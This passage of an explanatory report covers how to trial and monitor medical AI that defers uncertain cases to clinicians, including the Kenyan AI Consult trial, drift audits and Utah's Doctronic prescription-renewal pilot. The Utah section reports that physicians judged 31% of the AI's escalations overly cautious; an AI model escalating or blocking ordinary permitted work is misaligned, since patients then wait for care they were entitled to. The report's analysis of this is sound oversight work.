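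Hospitals have already run trials with a similar design. According to *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), software at six hospitals identified 6,030 adults with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and randomly assigned each to trigger an alert or not. The NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* reports that in that trial, 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died.

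The design has two faults. Each clinician sees cases in all three conditions, so she may work out that the AI has low confidence in some of the answers she is shown and become more sceptical of them all. Researchers also can't use silent withholding where clinicians would notice the missing answer or mistake its absence for a finding of low risk.

If a hospital can't randomise at all, it can compare patients just above and just below the deferral threshold. These patients should be similar, so a sudden change in error rate at the threshold is probably due to deferral. Palomba and colleagues show how to estimate this effect without knowing what the AI would have said about the deferred cases. The estimate applies only to borderline patients, which makes it useful for deciding whether to move the threshold a little. It also needs a lot of data. On four real datasets, most of the estimates were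 too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The designs differ mainly in which effects they can detect:

| Design | Reaction to a deferral | Patients' outcomes | Effects on patients the AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | No | No | No |
| Reader study | On stored cases | No | On stored cases |
| Both strategies on each patient | Yes, in a fixed order | No | No |
| Randomising clinicians or clinics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
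| Switching clinics in stages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Randomising at the moment of deferral | Yes | Yes, for deferred patients | No |

### The ethics of showing and withholding

In a hospital where the AI already answers for every patient, doctors see answers every day that the AI itself rates as unreliable. The trial therefore adds no risk for patients whose doctors go on seeing these answers, even though showing them sounds reckless. An unreliable answer may still be right most of the time. In the earlier example, the AI was right for 75% of the ambiguous patients it deferred.

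The objection is stronger where the AI acts alone, because "showing the answer" then means that a patient goes home, or has a biopsy, based on a result the software flagged as doubtful. That is hard to justify unless silent running has shown that clinicians do no better on these patients. It would be safer to let a clinician see the answer and make the decision, but the trial would then test a different arrangement.

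Withholding answers can look just as bad. In the same example, three-quarters of the withheld answers would have been right and might have helped the patient, while the rest would have been wrong and might have done harm. Nobody knows in advance how clinicians will use the answers. The kidney alert trial suggests that more information is not always better. Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) reports that in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without. This result comes from two of six hospitals and could be partly due to chance, but before the trial few people would have expected an alert to do harm. When informed people disagree about whether showing or withholding answers is safer, assigning patients randomly is fair to them.

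The trial still needs safeguards for patients. The man with wheezing and a possible allergic reaction should get urgent care in every arm, because no finding about deferral justifies delaying adrenaline. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if one arm does clearly worse. Researchers could also reveal every withheld answer once the clinician has recorded a first decision. That protects patients, but it makes later care more similar across the arms, so the trial can compare only the first decisions.

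### How many patients a trial needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of patients is:

**Patients per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

In the original 10,000-patient example, deferring the ambiguous cases lowers the overall error rate from 8% to 7%. Detecting that difference requires 7.85 × 0.1387 ÷ 0.0001, or about 10,900 patients per arm. Among the deferred patients, the error rate falls from 25% to 20%, which requires only about 1,090 per arm to detect.

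Both calculations describe the same 100 prevented errors. Palomba and colleagues show that the gain in overall accuracy equals the gain on deferred cases multiplied by the share of cases deferred. Here that is 5 points times 20%, or 1 point. The other 80% of patients add random variation to the larger trial without adding any difference between the arms.

Researchers need to follow only a tenth as many patients in the smaller trial as in the larger one, but they have to wait for the AI to defer. At a deferral rate of 20%, about 10,900 patients must pass through the system to produce the 2,180 deferred cases for two arms, compared with 21,800 patients in the larger trial. Comparing all three conditions (answer, notice and silence) with each other takes about 1,460 deferred cases per condition, after correcting for the three comparisons.

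The calculation also assumes that the AI's answer would have been final. If a clinician makes the decision with or without that answer, the difference may be much smaller than 5 points, since she would have corrected some of the AI's errors. Jabbour and colleagues found a 5-point difference in treatment accuracy even though every score they withheld was mostly wrong.

More importantly, the smaller trial can't detect harm to patients whose cases the AI answers. Suppose deferred cases keep clinicians so busy that they stop catching some of the AI's confident mistakes, and the error rate among these 8,000 patients rises from 3.75% to 5%. The 100 extra errors would cancel the whole benefit, but the trial of deferred cases would still show an improvement. It also can't show whether the hospital would be better off without the AI.

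If deferral is meant to save labour without increasing errors, the trial has to rule out an increase larger than some margin. With an 8% error rate in both arms and a margin of 1 percentage point, this takes about 11,600 patients per arm.

All these figures are too low for a trial that randomises clinicians. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so fifty of them provide less information than fifty patients of different clinicians. Researchers allow for this with a multiplier:

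**Multiplier = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation**

With 50 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, and the larger trial needs about 21,600 patients, or roughly 430 clinicians, per arm. If researchers analyse only the ten or so deferred cases per clinician, the multiplier is 1.18 and each arm needs about 1,290 deferred cases. Randomising each deferred case separately largely avoids this increase in sample size, because every clinician then contributes patients to every arm.

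### Choosing what to measure

The main outcome should be harm over all patients, with weights that the researchers fix in advance. They should report missed disease separately. In the earlier cancer example, deferral raises the share of deferred patients with a missed cancer from 3% to 6%. A trial with about 750 deferred patients per arm could detect that increase, so even the smaller trial should include this outcome.

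Time to correct treatment shows whether deferral causes delay. The clock should start when the patient arrives and stop at the first correct treatment, whoever gave it. Patients who never get the correct treatment have to stay in the analysis, or a strategy that leaves patients without it will look faster than it is.

Researchers should count additional tests by type and result. In the Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues found that AI advice led physicians to order fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. A total would have hidden both changes. The researchers knew what the unordered tests would have shown because they offered tests for these conditions to patients with relevant symptoms even when the physician hadn't ordered them.

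Clinicians' workload should include the minutes they spend on deferred cases and the extra time that other patients wait as a result.

Ratings of medical notes are cheap and quick to collect, but they aren't a reliable substitute for these outcomes, because a reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell what the health worker overlooked. In the Nigerian study, health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the AI's feedback, and academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement, and the laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of disease.

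### The Kenyan trial

A randomised trial of AI Consult shows how hard it can be to turn better decisions into better outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who has learned something from the tool can't forget it when seeing the next patient.

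AI Consult runs in the background each time a clinician finishes part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A language model, GPT-4o, compares the record with its instructions and some worked examples, then returns a colour. Korom and colleagues describe what the clinician sees in an almost identical version:

- Green, for no concerns, appears as a check mark.
- Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
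- Red, for a possible danger to the patient, opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Penda set the thresholds mostly by rewriting the instructions. Missing vital signs trigger a red warning. At first, gaps in the patient's history often did too, but Penda relaxed that rule because clinicians start to ignore a tool that interrupts too often.

The tool therefore interrupted based on how likely and how serious the harm to the patient seemed, not on how sure it was of its own advice. A green mark could mean that the plan was sound or that the model had missed a problem. The trial compared this tool with no AI, so it does not show whether deferral works, but anyone planning a deferral trial can learn from it.

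A panel of family physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. The odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI, and the result for diagnoses was similar. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients treated with AI and 2.0% of those treated without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

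The notes may have improved more than the care did. AI Consult reads the notes and prompts clinicians to fix them, so its first effect should be better notes. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, on another explanation that could also be true. Many primary-care patients recover with little treatment, so even much better reasoning may barely change their outcomes.

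The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from any advice tool. Their adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per arm before allowing for clustering, compared with about 4,700 in the trial. For rarer events such as hospitalisation and death, they cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

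The sample size calculation allowed for clustering with a multiplier of 1.5. With about 90 patients per clinician, that implies a correlation of less than 0.006 between outcomes of the same clinician's patients. A correlation of 0.02 would have required a multiplier of nearly 2.8, so the correlation is worth measuring during silent running instead of guessing.

In the raw percentages, treatment failure was slightly more common with AI, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably changed because the arms drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI arm and 24 in the other arm, while another had 90 and 585. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result that doesn't depend on adjustment is more convincing. Researchers can reduce the imbalance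 by randomising clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda did in its earlier rollout.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Anyone who can choose the deferral threshold after seeing the results can make almost any system look good. Researchers should publish the threshold, the software version, the error weights and the main analysis before they enrol the first patient. PATH published the protocol for the Kenyan trial, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making*, in March 2025, and enrolment began in late April. Penda had already adjusted its warning thresholds during a month of live use in the earlier study. Adjustments should be made before the trial, as these were, because if the threshold changes partway through, patients before and after the change have received different treatments.

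The analysis should count all patients in their assigned arm, even if a clinician saw an answer that the trial meant to withhold. It should also include patients whose data the AI couldn't use, since it would defer many of them.

The software that assigns patients needs testing too. In the Nigerian study, physicians always saw the plan written without AI before the one written with it because of an error, and Abaluck and colleagues had to exclude 169 of 660 visits from the blinded ratings. In Kenya, a faulty setting briefly gave some clinicians in the control arm access to AI Consult. In a deferral trial, a similar fault could show answers that the software should have withheld, so someone should check the logs in the first week.

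### What the reporting guidelines leave out

The CONSORT-AI checklist adds 14 items for trials of AI to the standard reporting checklist for randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). The DECIDE-AI checklist covers the first small studies in which an AI affects real patients, and has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*).

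Several CONSORT-AI items are useful for reporting trials of deferral. Researchers should state which version of the AI they used, how they handled poor-quality data, what the AI's output was, and how it led to decisions, including any thresholds. They should also report an analysis of the AI's errors or explain why they didn't do one.

CONSORT-AI has no item for deferral, so researchers can report the same event in different ways. If the AI gives no answer on a blurred scan, they can call it an excluded input, poor-quality data, an output or a performance error. The guideline's definition of performance error includes "the inability to produce an output" but lets the investigators decide what counts. Excluding poor-quality data before randomisation is the most serious problem, because it can remove the patients whose cases the AI would defer. A trial could then follow the guideline and still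 provide little evidence about those patients.

DECIDE-AI has a different gap because Vasey and colleagues wrote it for systems that support human decisions, not replace them. A system that settles confident cases alone is therefore partly outside its scope. The checklist reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* calls for a description of the AI's planned place in the care pathway. For a deferring system, that description should include where deferred patients go and how long they wait.

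The DECIDE-AI group left users' trust in the AI out of its reporting guidelines because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it, according to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*. A deferral trial can measure clinicians' behaviour instead of relying on what they say in a survey. If they accept more of the AI's wrong answers once it starts to defer, they have come to trust it too much.

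Until the guidelines cover deferral, researchers should report the rule and threshold for deferring, the exact message clinicians saw, who took over the deferred cases, and what answer the AI withheld. The trial's flow diagram, which normally shows how many patients entered and left each arm, should have a separate branch that follows deferred patients to their final outcome.

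## Keeping a deferring system safe after launch

A trial tests one version of the software on the patients, scanners and staff a hospital has at the time, and all of these change afterwards. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* (Lundström and Lindvall, 2022) gives examples from medical imaging: a manufacturer updates a CT scanner's software, a pandemic changes who comes for a scan, or a new guideline sends different patients to the hospital. Such changes are called drift. A mismatch can also exist from the first day at a new site. In one study the paper cites, two of three commercial AI products for mammography had trouble generalising.

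### Drift that nobody notices

Suppose the hypothetical hospital sees 10,000 patients every week. The AI defers 2,000 and errs on 3.75% of the other 8,000, and then the hospital installs a new scanner.

If the new images differ from the AI's training data, its confidence scores may fall and it may defer more often. Staff will notice quickly because their queue will grow. With 10,000 patients a week, a 20% deferral rate rarely varies by more than 0.8 percentage points by chance.

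But the AI may also be wrong more often while staying just as confident. If its error rate on the cases it answers rises from 3.75% to 6%, it makes 480 errors a week instead of 300. Clinicians still make 400 errors on the deferred cases, so the total rises from 700 to 880, more than the 800 that clinicians would make without AI. The deferral rate is still 20% and the deferred cases look the same as before, so a hospital that audits only those cases would miss the extra errors.

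Monitoring the AI's output takes little effort but catches only some of these problems. Lundström and Lindvall point out that the images can change in a way that reduces accuracy without changing the overall pattern of results. An AI that used to flag 5% of scans as suspicious may still flag 5%, but the wrong ones. Lundström and Lindvall also suggest logging every case in which a clinician overrules the AI. That works where clinicians see every case, but not where the AI acts alone, because no clinician is there to overrule it.

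### Auditing the answered cases

The hospital therefore needs clinicians to check a random sample of the cases that the AI answered. They should decide each case without seeing the AI's answer, because of automation bias. If the sample contains no serious errors, a simple formula called the rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

**Highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of cases audited**

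The 3 comes from finding the highest true error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This equals 5% when np is about 3.

Even if an audit of 3,000 cases finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could therefore be as high as about 0.1%. At 8,000 answers a week, that rate would mean about eight a week, or about 400 a year. If the audit finds one serious error, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%.

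The rule holds only if the auditors can recognise errors and nothing changes during the audit. A second radiologist may miss the same tumour as the AI, so the hospital should also link its records to later diagnoses, as breast-screening programmes do to find interval cancers. If the hospital takes two years to check 3,000 cases, many may come from a scanner it no longer uses.

A purely random sample includes few cases from small groups. If 5% of the answered patients belong to one group, an audit of 3,000 contains about 150 of them, and even if auditors find no serious errors in those 150, the group's true rate could still be as high as 2%. The hospital can check extra cases from such a group, or from a new scanner, as long as it then weights each group's error rate by its share of all answers. Suppose 7,500 answers a week come from old scanners and 500 from the new one, and auditors find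 6 errors in 150 cases from the old scanners and 15 in 150 from the new one. The error rate in the audit is 7%, but the hospital's overall rate is about 4.4%, because the old scanners produce most of the answers and have an error rate of only 4%.

### When deferred cases pile up

Suppose the hospital's clinicians can decide 2,500 deferred cases a week. The simplest queueing model treats them as one fast worker and assumes that cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time:

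**Average time to a decision = 1 ÷ (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals)**

An increase in the deferral rate from 20% to 24% is enough to raise arrivals from 2,000 to 2,400 and make the average time five times as long, from 1/500 to 1/100 of a week.

In a 40-hour week, these times are about 5 and 24 minutes, which would not harm most patients. The greater danger is that a service running near its limit recovers slowly from any disruption. Suppose half of the clinicians are ill for a week and the team can decide only 1,250 cases. At 2,000 arrivals a week, 750 cases are left over, and the full team clears them in a week and a half. At 2,400 arrivals a week, 1,150 cases are left over, and clearing them takes eleven and a half weeks because the full team has room for only 100 extra cases a week. If arrivals stay above 2,500 a week, the backlog keeps growing.

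### Should the threshold follow capacity?

If the deferral threshold is fixed, the AI applies the same standard for answering however long the queue is, and waiting times vary. The threshold can instead follow capacity, so that the AI defers only as many cases as clinicians can take. This controls waiting times, but the standard for answering then varies with capacity.

The earlier table of confidence thresholds shows how a shortage of clinician time can affect safety. At a threshold of 0.9, the AI answers 500 of 1,000 patients and gets 10 wrong. If holidays leave clinicians with time for only 300 deferred cases, the threshold has to drop to 0.8, where the AI answers 700 and gets 28 wrong. It is wrong about 18 of the 200 additional patients, or 9%. If clinicians would have been wrong about 5% of them, eight more patients get a wrong decision. That may be better than leaving 200 people to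 wait for weeks, but the hospital should know about the extra errors when it makes the choice.

Adjusting the AI's confidence threshold to fit clinicians' capacity for deferred cases is particularly risky under drift. If a new scanner makes the AI unsure about more patients, the threshold falls and the AI answers many of those cases anyway. The hospital also loses its easiest warning sign, a rising deferral rate. It should therefore monitor the threshold itself, since a steady fall means the AI is answering cases it would previously have deferred.

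A mixed rule seems better than either. The AI always defers cases that clinicians handle clearly better, and clinicians' capacity determines only whether it defers cases where the expected difference is small. If clinicians can't handle even the first group, changing the threshold won't fix the problem, and the hospital needs more clinicians or fewer appointments.

### When deferral works better for some patients than others

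Deferral can make an AI's answers more accurate on average while leaving one group worse off. In this invented example, the AI defers 20% of patients in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate if the AI answers everyone | 8% | 12% | 8.4% |
| Patients answered with deferral | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Errors among them | 216 | 104 | 320 |
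| Error rate among them | 3% | 13% | 4% |

The average error rate falls by more than half, but the gap between the groups grows from 4 percentage points to 10. This is because the AI has low confidence in most of its group A mistakes but high confidence in its group B mistakes. For example, disease might look different in group B, so the AI mistakes it for healthy tissue.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that this risk is real and calls it "an insidious failure mode", because the average looks good unless someone checks each group. It also finds that abstention can work well if the AI is equally accurate for every group before it starts to abstain. That suggests improving the AI for group B first, instead of relying on deferral to make up for its weakness. The paper covers only accuracy on answered cases and leaves the downsides of abstaining,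 and the fairness of answering some groups less often, to later research.

Suppose instead that the AI defers 40% of patients in group B and 18% in group A. The higher rate could protect more patients in group B from an unreliable answer, but it could also worsen their access to care by making more of them wait or travel. The deferral rates can't show which is happening. Making the rates equal wouldn't show this either, because a developer could do that by deferring random patients from group A.

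Whether deferral makes patients safer depends on what happens to the 400 deferred patients in group B. Suppose the AI would have been wrong about 100 of them, clinicians are wrong about 15% of those they see, and 40% of the 400 have the disease. If all 400 see a clinician, there are 60 errors, so deferral prevents 40. If only 64% do, as in the trial of retinal screening in young people, clinicians make about 38 errors and about 58 people with the disease go undiagnosed, so deferral prevents only about four errors. Below 60% attendance, deferral causes more errors than it prevents, even though clinicians are more accurate than the AI.

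A hospital needs four figures for each patient group: how often the AI would have been wrong on the deferred cases, how often clinicians are wrong on them, how long patients wait, and how many never get a decision. Clinicians may be more accurate than the AI for one group and less accurate for another in the same hospital. A conformal guarantee for each group can limit the AI's errors, but it doesn't ensure that deferred patients see a clinician. If patients in a group are not reaching the clinician, arranging transport or a same-day review may help more than a new threshold.

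### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI made by Doctronic. It covers about 190 medicines and can't write new prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules during the pilot. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains a rare public example of monitoring rules for a medical AI that defers.

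The AI checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the old prescription and a prescription database, then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and recent blood tests. It passes the request to a physician in these situations:

- The database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The information conflicts, or suggests a complication from the medicine.
- The case is more complex than a preset limit allows.
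- The patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

If the AI can't identify the patient or read the label, it abstains without deferring, and the patient gets an email address for technical support. Someone about to run out of blood-pressure tablets may need more than that.

Doctronic's physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they are sent, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Sampling the AI's own approvals is the right approach, but the samples are small. Finding no serious errors in 250 patients would still be consistent with a serious error rate of up to 1.2%, and finding none in 1,250 patients with a rate of up to 0.24%. If the service later handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians reviewing 5% to 10% of them would need two and a half to five years to review 3,000.

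Later accounts of the phases differ from the agreement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first phase as 250 requests for each group of medicines, which would be a stronger check than the agreement sets out. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second phase will sample only 10% of cases, so that phase would be checked less thoroughly than agreed.

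In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed that 9%, and at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all recommended renewals. The 97% figure is lenient because the second physician didn't review the renewals that the first had approved, and might have disagreed with some of them.

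Agreement is also a limited test because the physicians judged each request from what the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, they couldn't know about it. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In May, the state considered whether to require access to patients' health records, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The American College of Physicians wrote more broadly to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety.

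According to Nonalgorithmic, which cites data obtained by local journalists, people made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Two physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. If they reviewed the renewals the AI completed, they disagreed with more than 2% of them. Doctronic has reported no adverse events, but zero events in 600 renewals would still be consistent with a true rate of 0.5%, and the agreement requires the company to report only the events it becomes aware of. A full assessment would also check whether the patients behind the other 1,700 or so requests got their medicine.

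The pilot also shows why someone has to control the threshold for escalation. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious, or about 87 per 1,000 requests, and thought the other 193 were right. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, but a looser threshold would probably approve some requests from both groups. The state's AI office, quoted by TechTarget, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

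Under the agreement, the office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division, and either the office or the company can end the pilot at any time. But the protocol gives no numbers for the preset limits or for the benchmarks the AI must meet, and it provides for regular updates to "safety parameters", so Doctronic could argue that it needs no permission to make the AI escalate less. Medical oversight has also been thin. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists on the pilot's oversight board is a doctor. The state has since recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review Doctronic's figures, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is adding outside evaluators.

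### A monitoring plan

A plan for the invented hospital, with 10,000 patients a week, could look like this:

| Measure | How often | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | Weekly | Outside 18.8% to 21.2% |
| Errors in 300 audited answers a week | Every four weeks | 65 or more in 1,200, when 45 are expected |
| Serious errors in answered cases | As they occur | Any |
| Rescued and lost cases | Quarterly | More lost than rescued |
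| Oldest deferred case without a decision | Daily | A limit set by clinicians for each condition |

The hospital should calculate each measure for every site, scanner and patient group as well as overall. Small groups need wider limits, because chance affects them more. For a group with 500 patients a week, the limits on the deferral rate would be about 14.6% and 25.4%.

These limits are three standard errors from the expected value, where one standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Limits at two standard errors would catch problems sooner, but with 20 groups checked every week they would produce about 50 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them. Limits at three would produce about three a year. With these wider limits, if the error rate on answered cases rises to 6%, the audit has about an 80% chance of raising the alarm in the first full four-week period.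 If the rate rises only to 5%, which is enough to cancel the benefit of deferral in this example, the chance is about 25%, so the hospital should also look at the trend over several periods.

The audit takes up capacity too. If clinicians can handle 2,500 cases a week, 2,000 deferred cases and 300 audit cases leave room for only 200 more. Suppose an alarm then leads the hospital to turn off the AI for a scanner that handles 500 patients a week. Clinicians already see about 100 of those patients, so they gain 400 cases, bringing the total to 2,700. The hospital has to plan in advance where the extra readers will come from, or managers will be tempted to leave the AI running.

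Any senior clinician on duty should be able to switch off the AI's independent answers for a scanner or a patient group at once. But loosening the threshold so that the AI defers less should require written approval from a clinical safety lead who isn't responsible for waiting times, and the vendor should not be able to make this change alone.

Before approving a lower threshold, the safety lead needs evidence about the cases the AI would newly answer. Past audits can't provide it, because clinicians decided those cases instead of the AI. In the example where the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the AI was wrong in 2% of the cases it already answered and 9% of the new ones. Silent running can measure the error rate in new cases safely, because clinicians still decide them.
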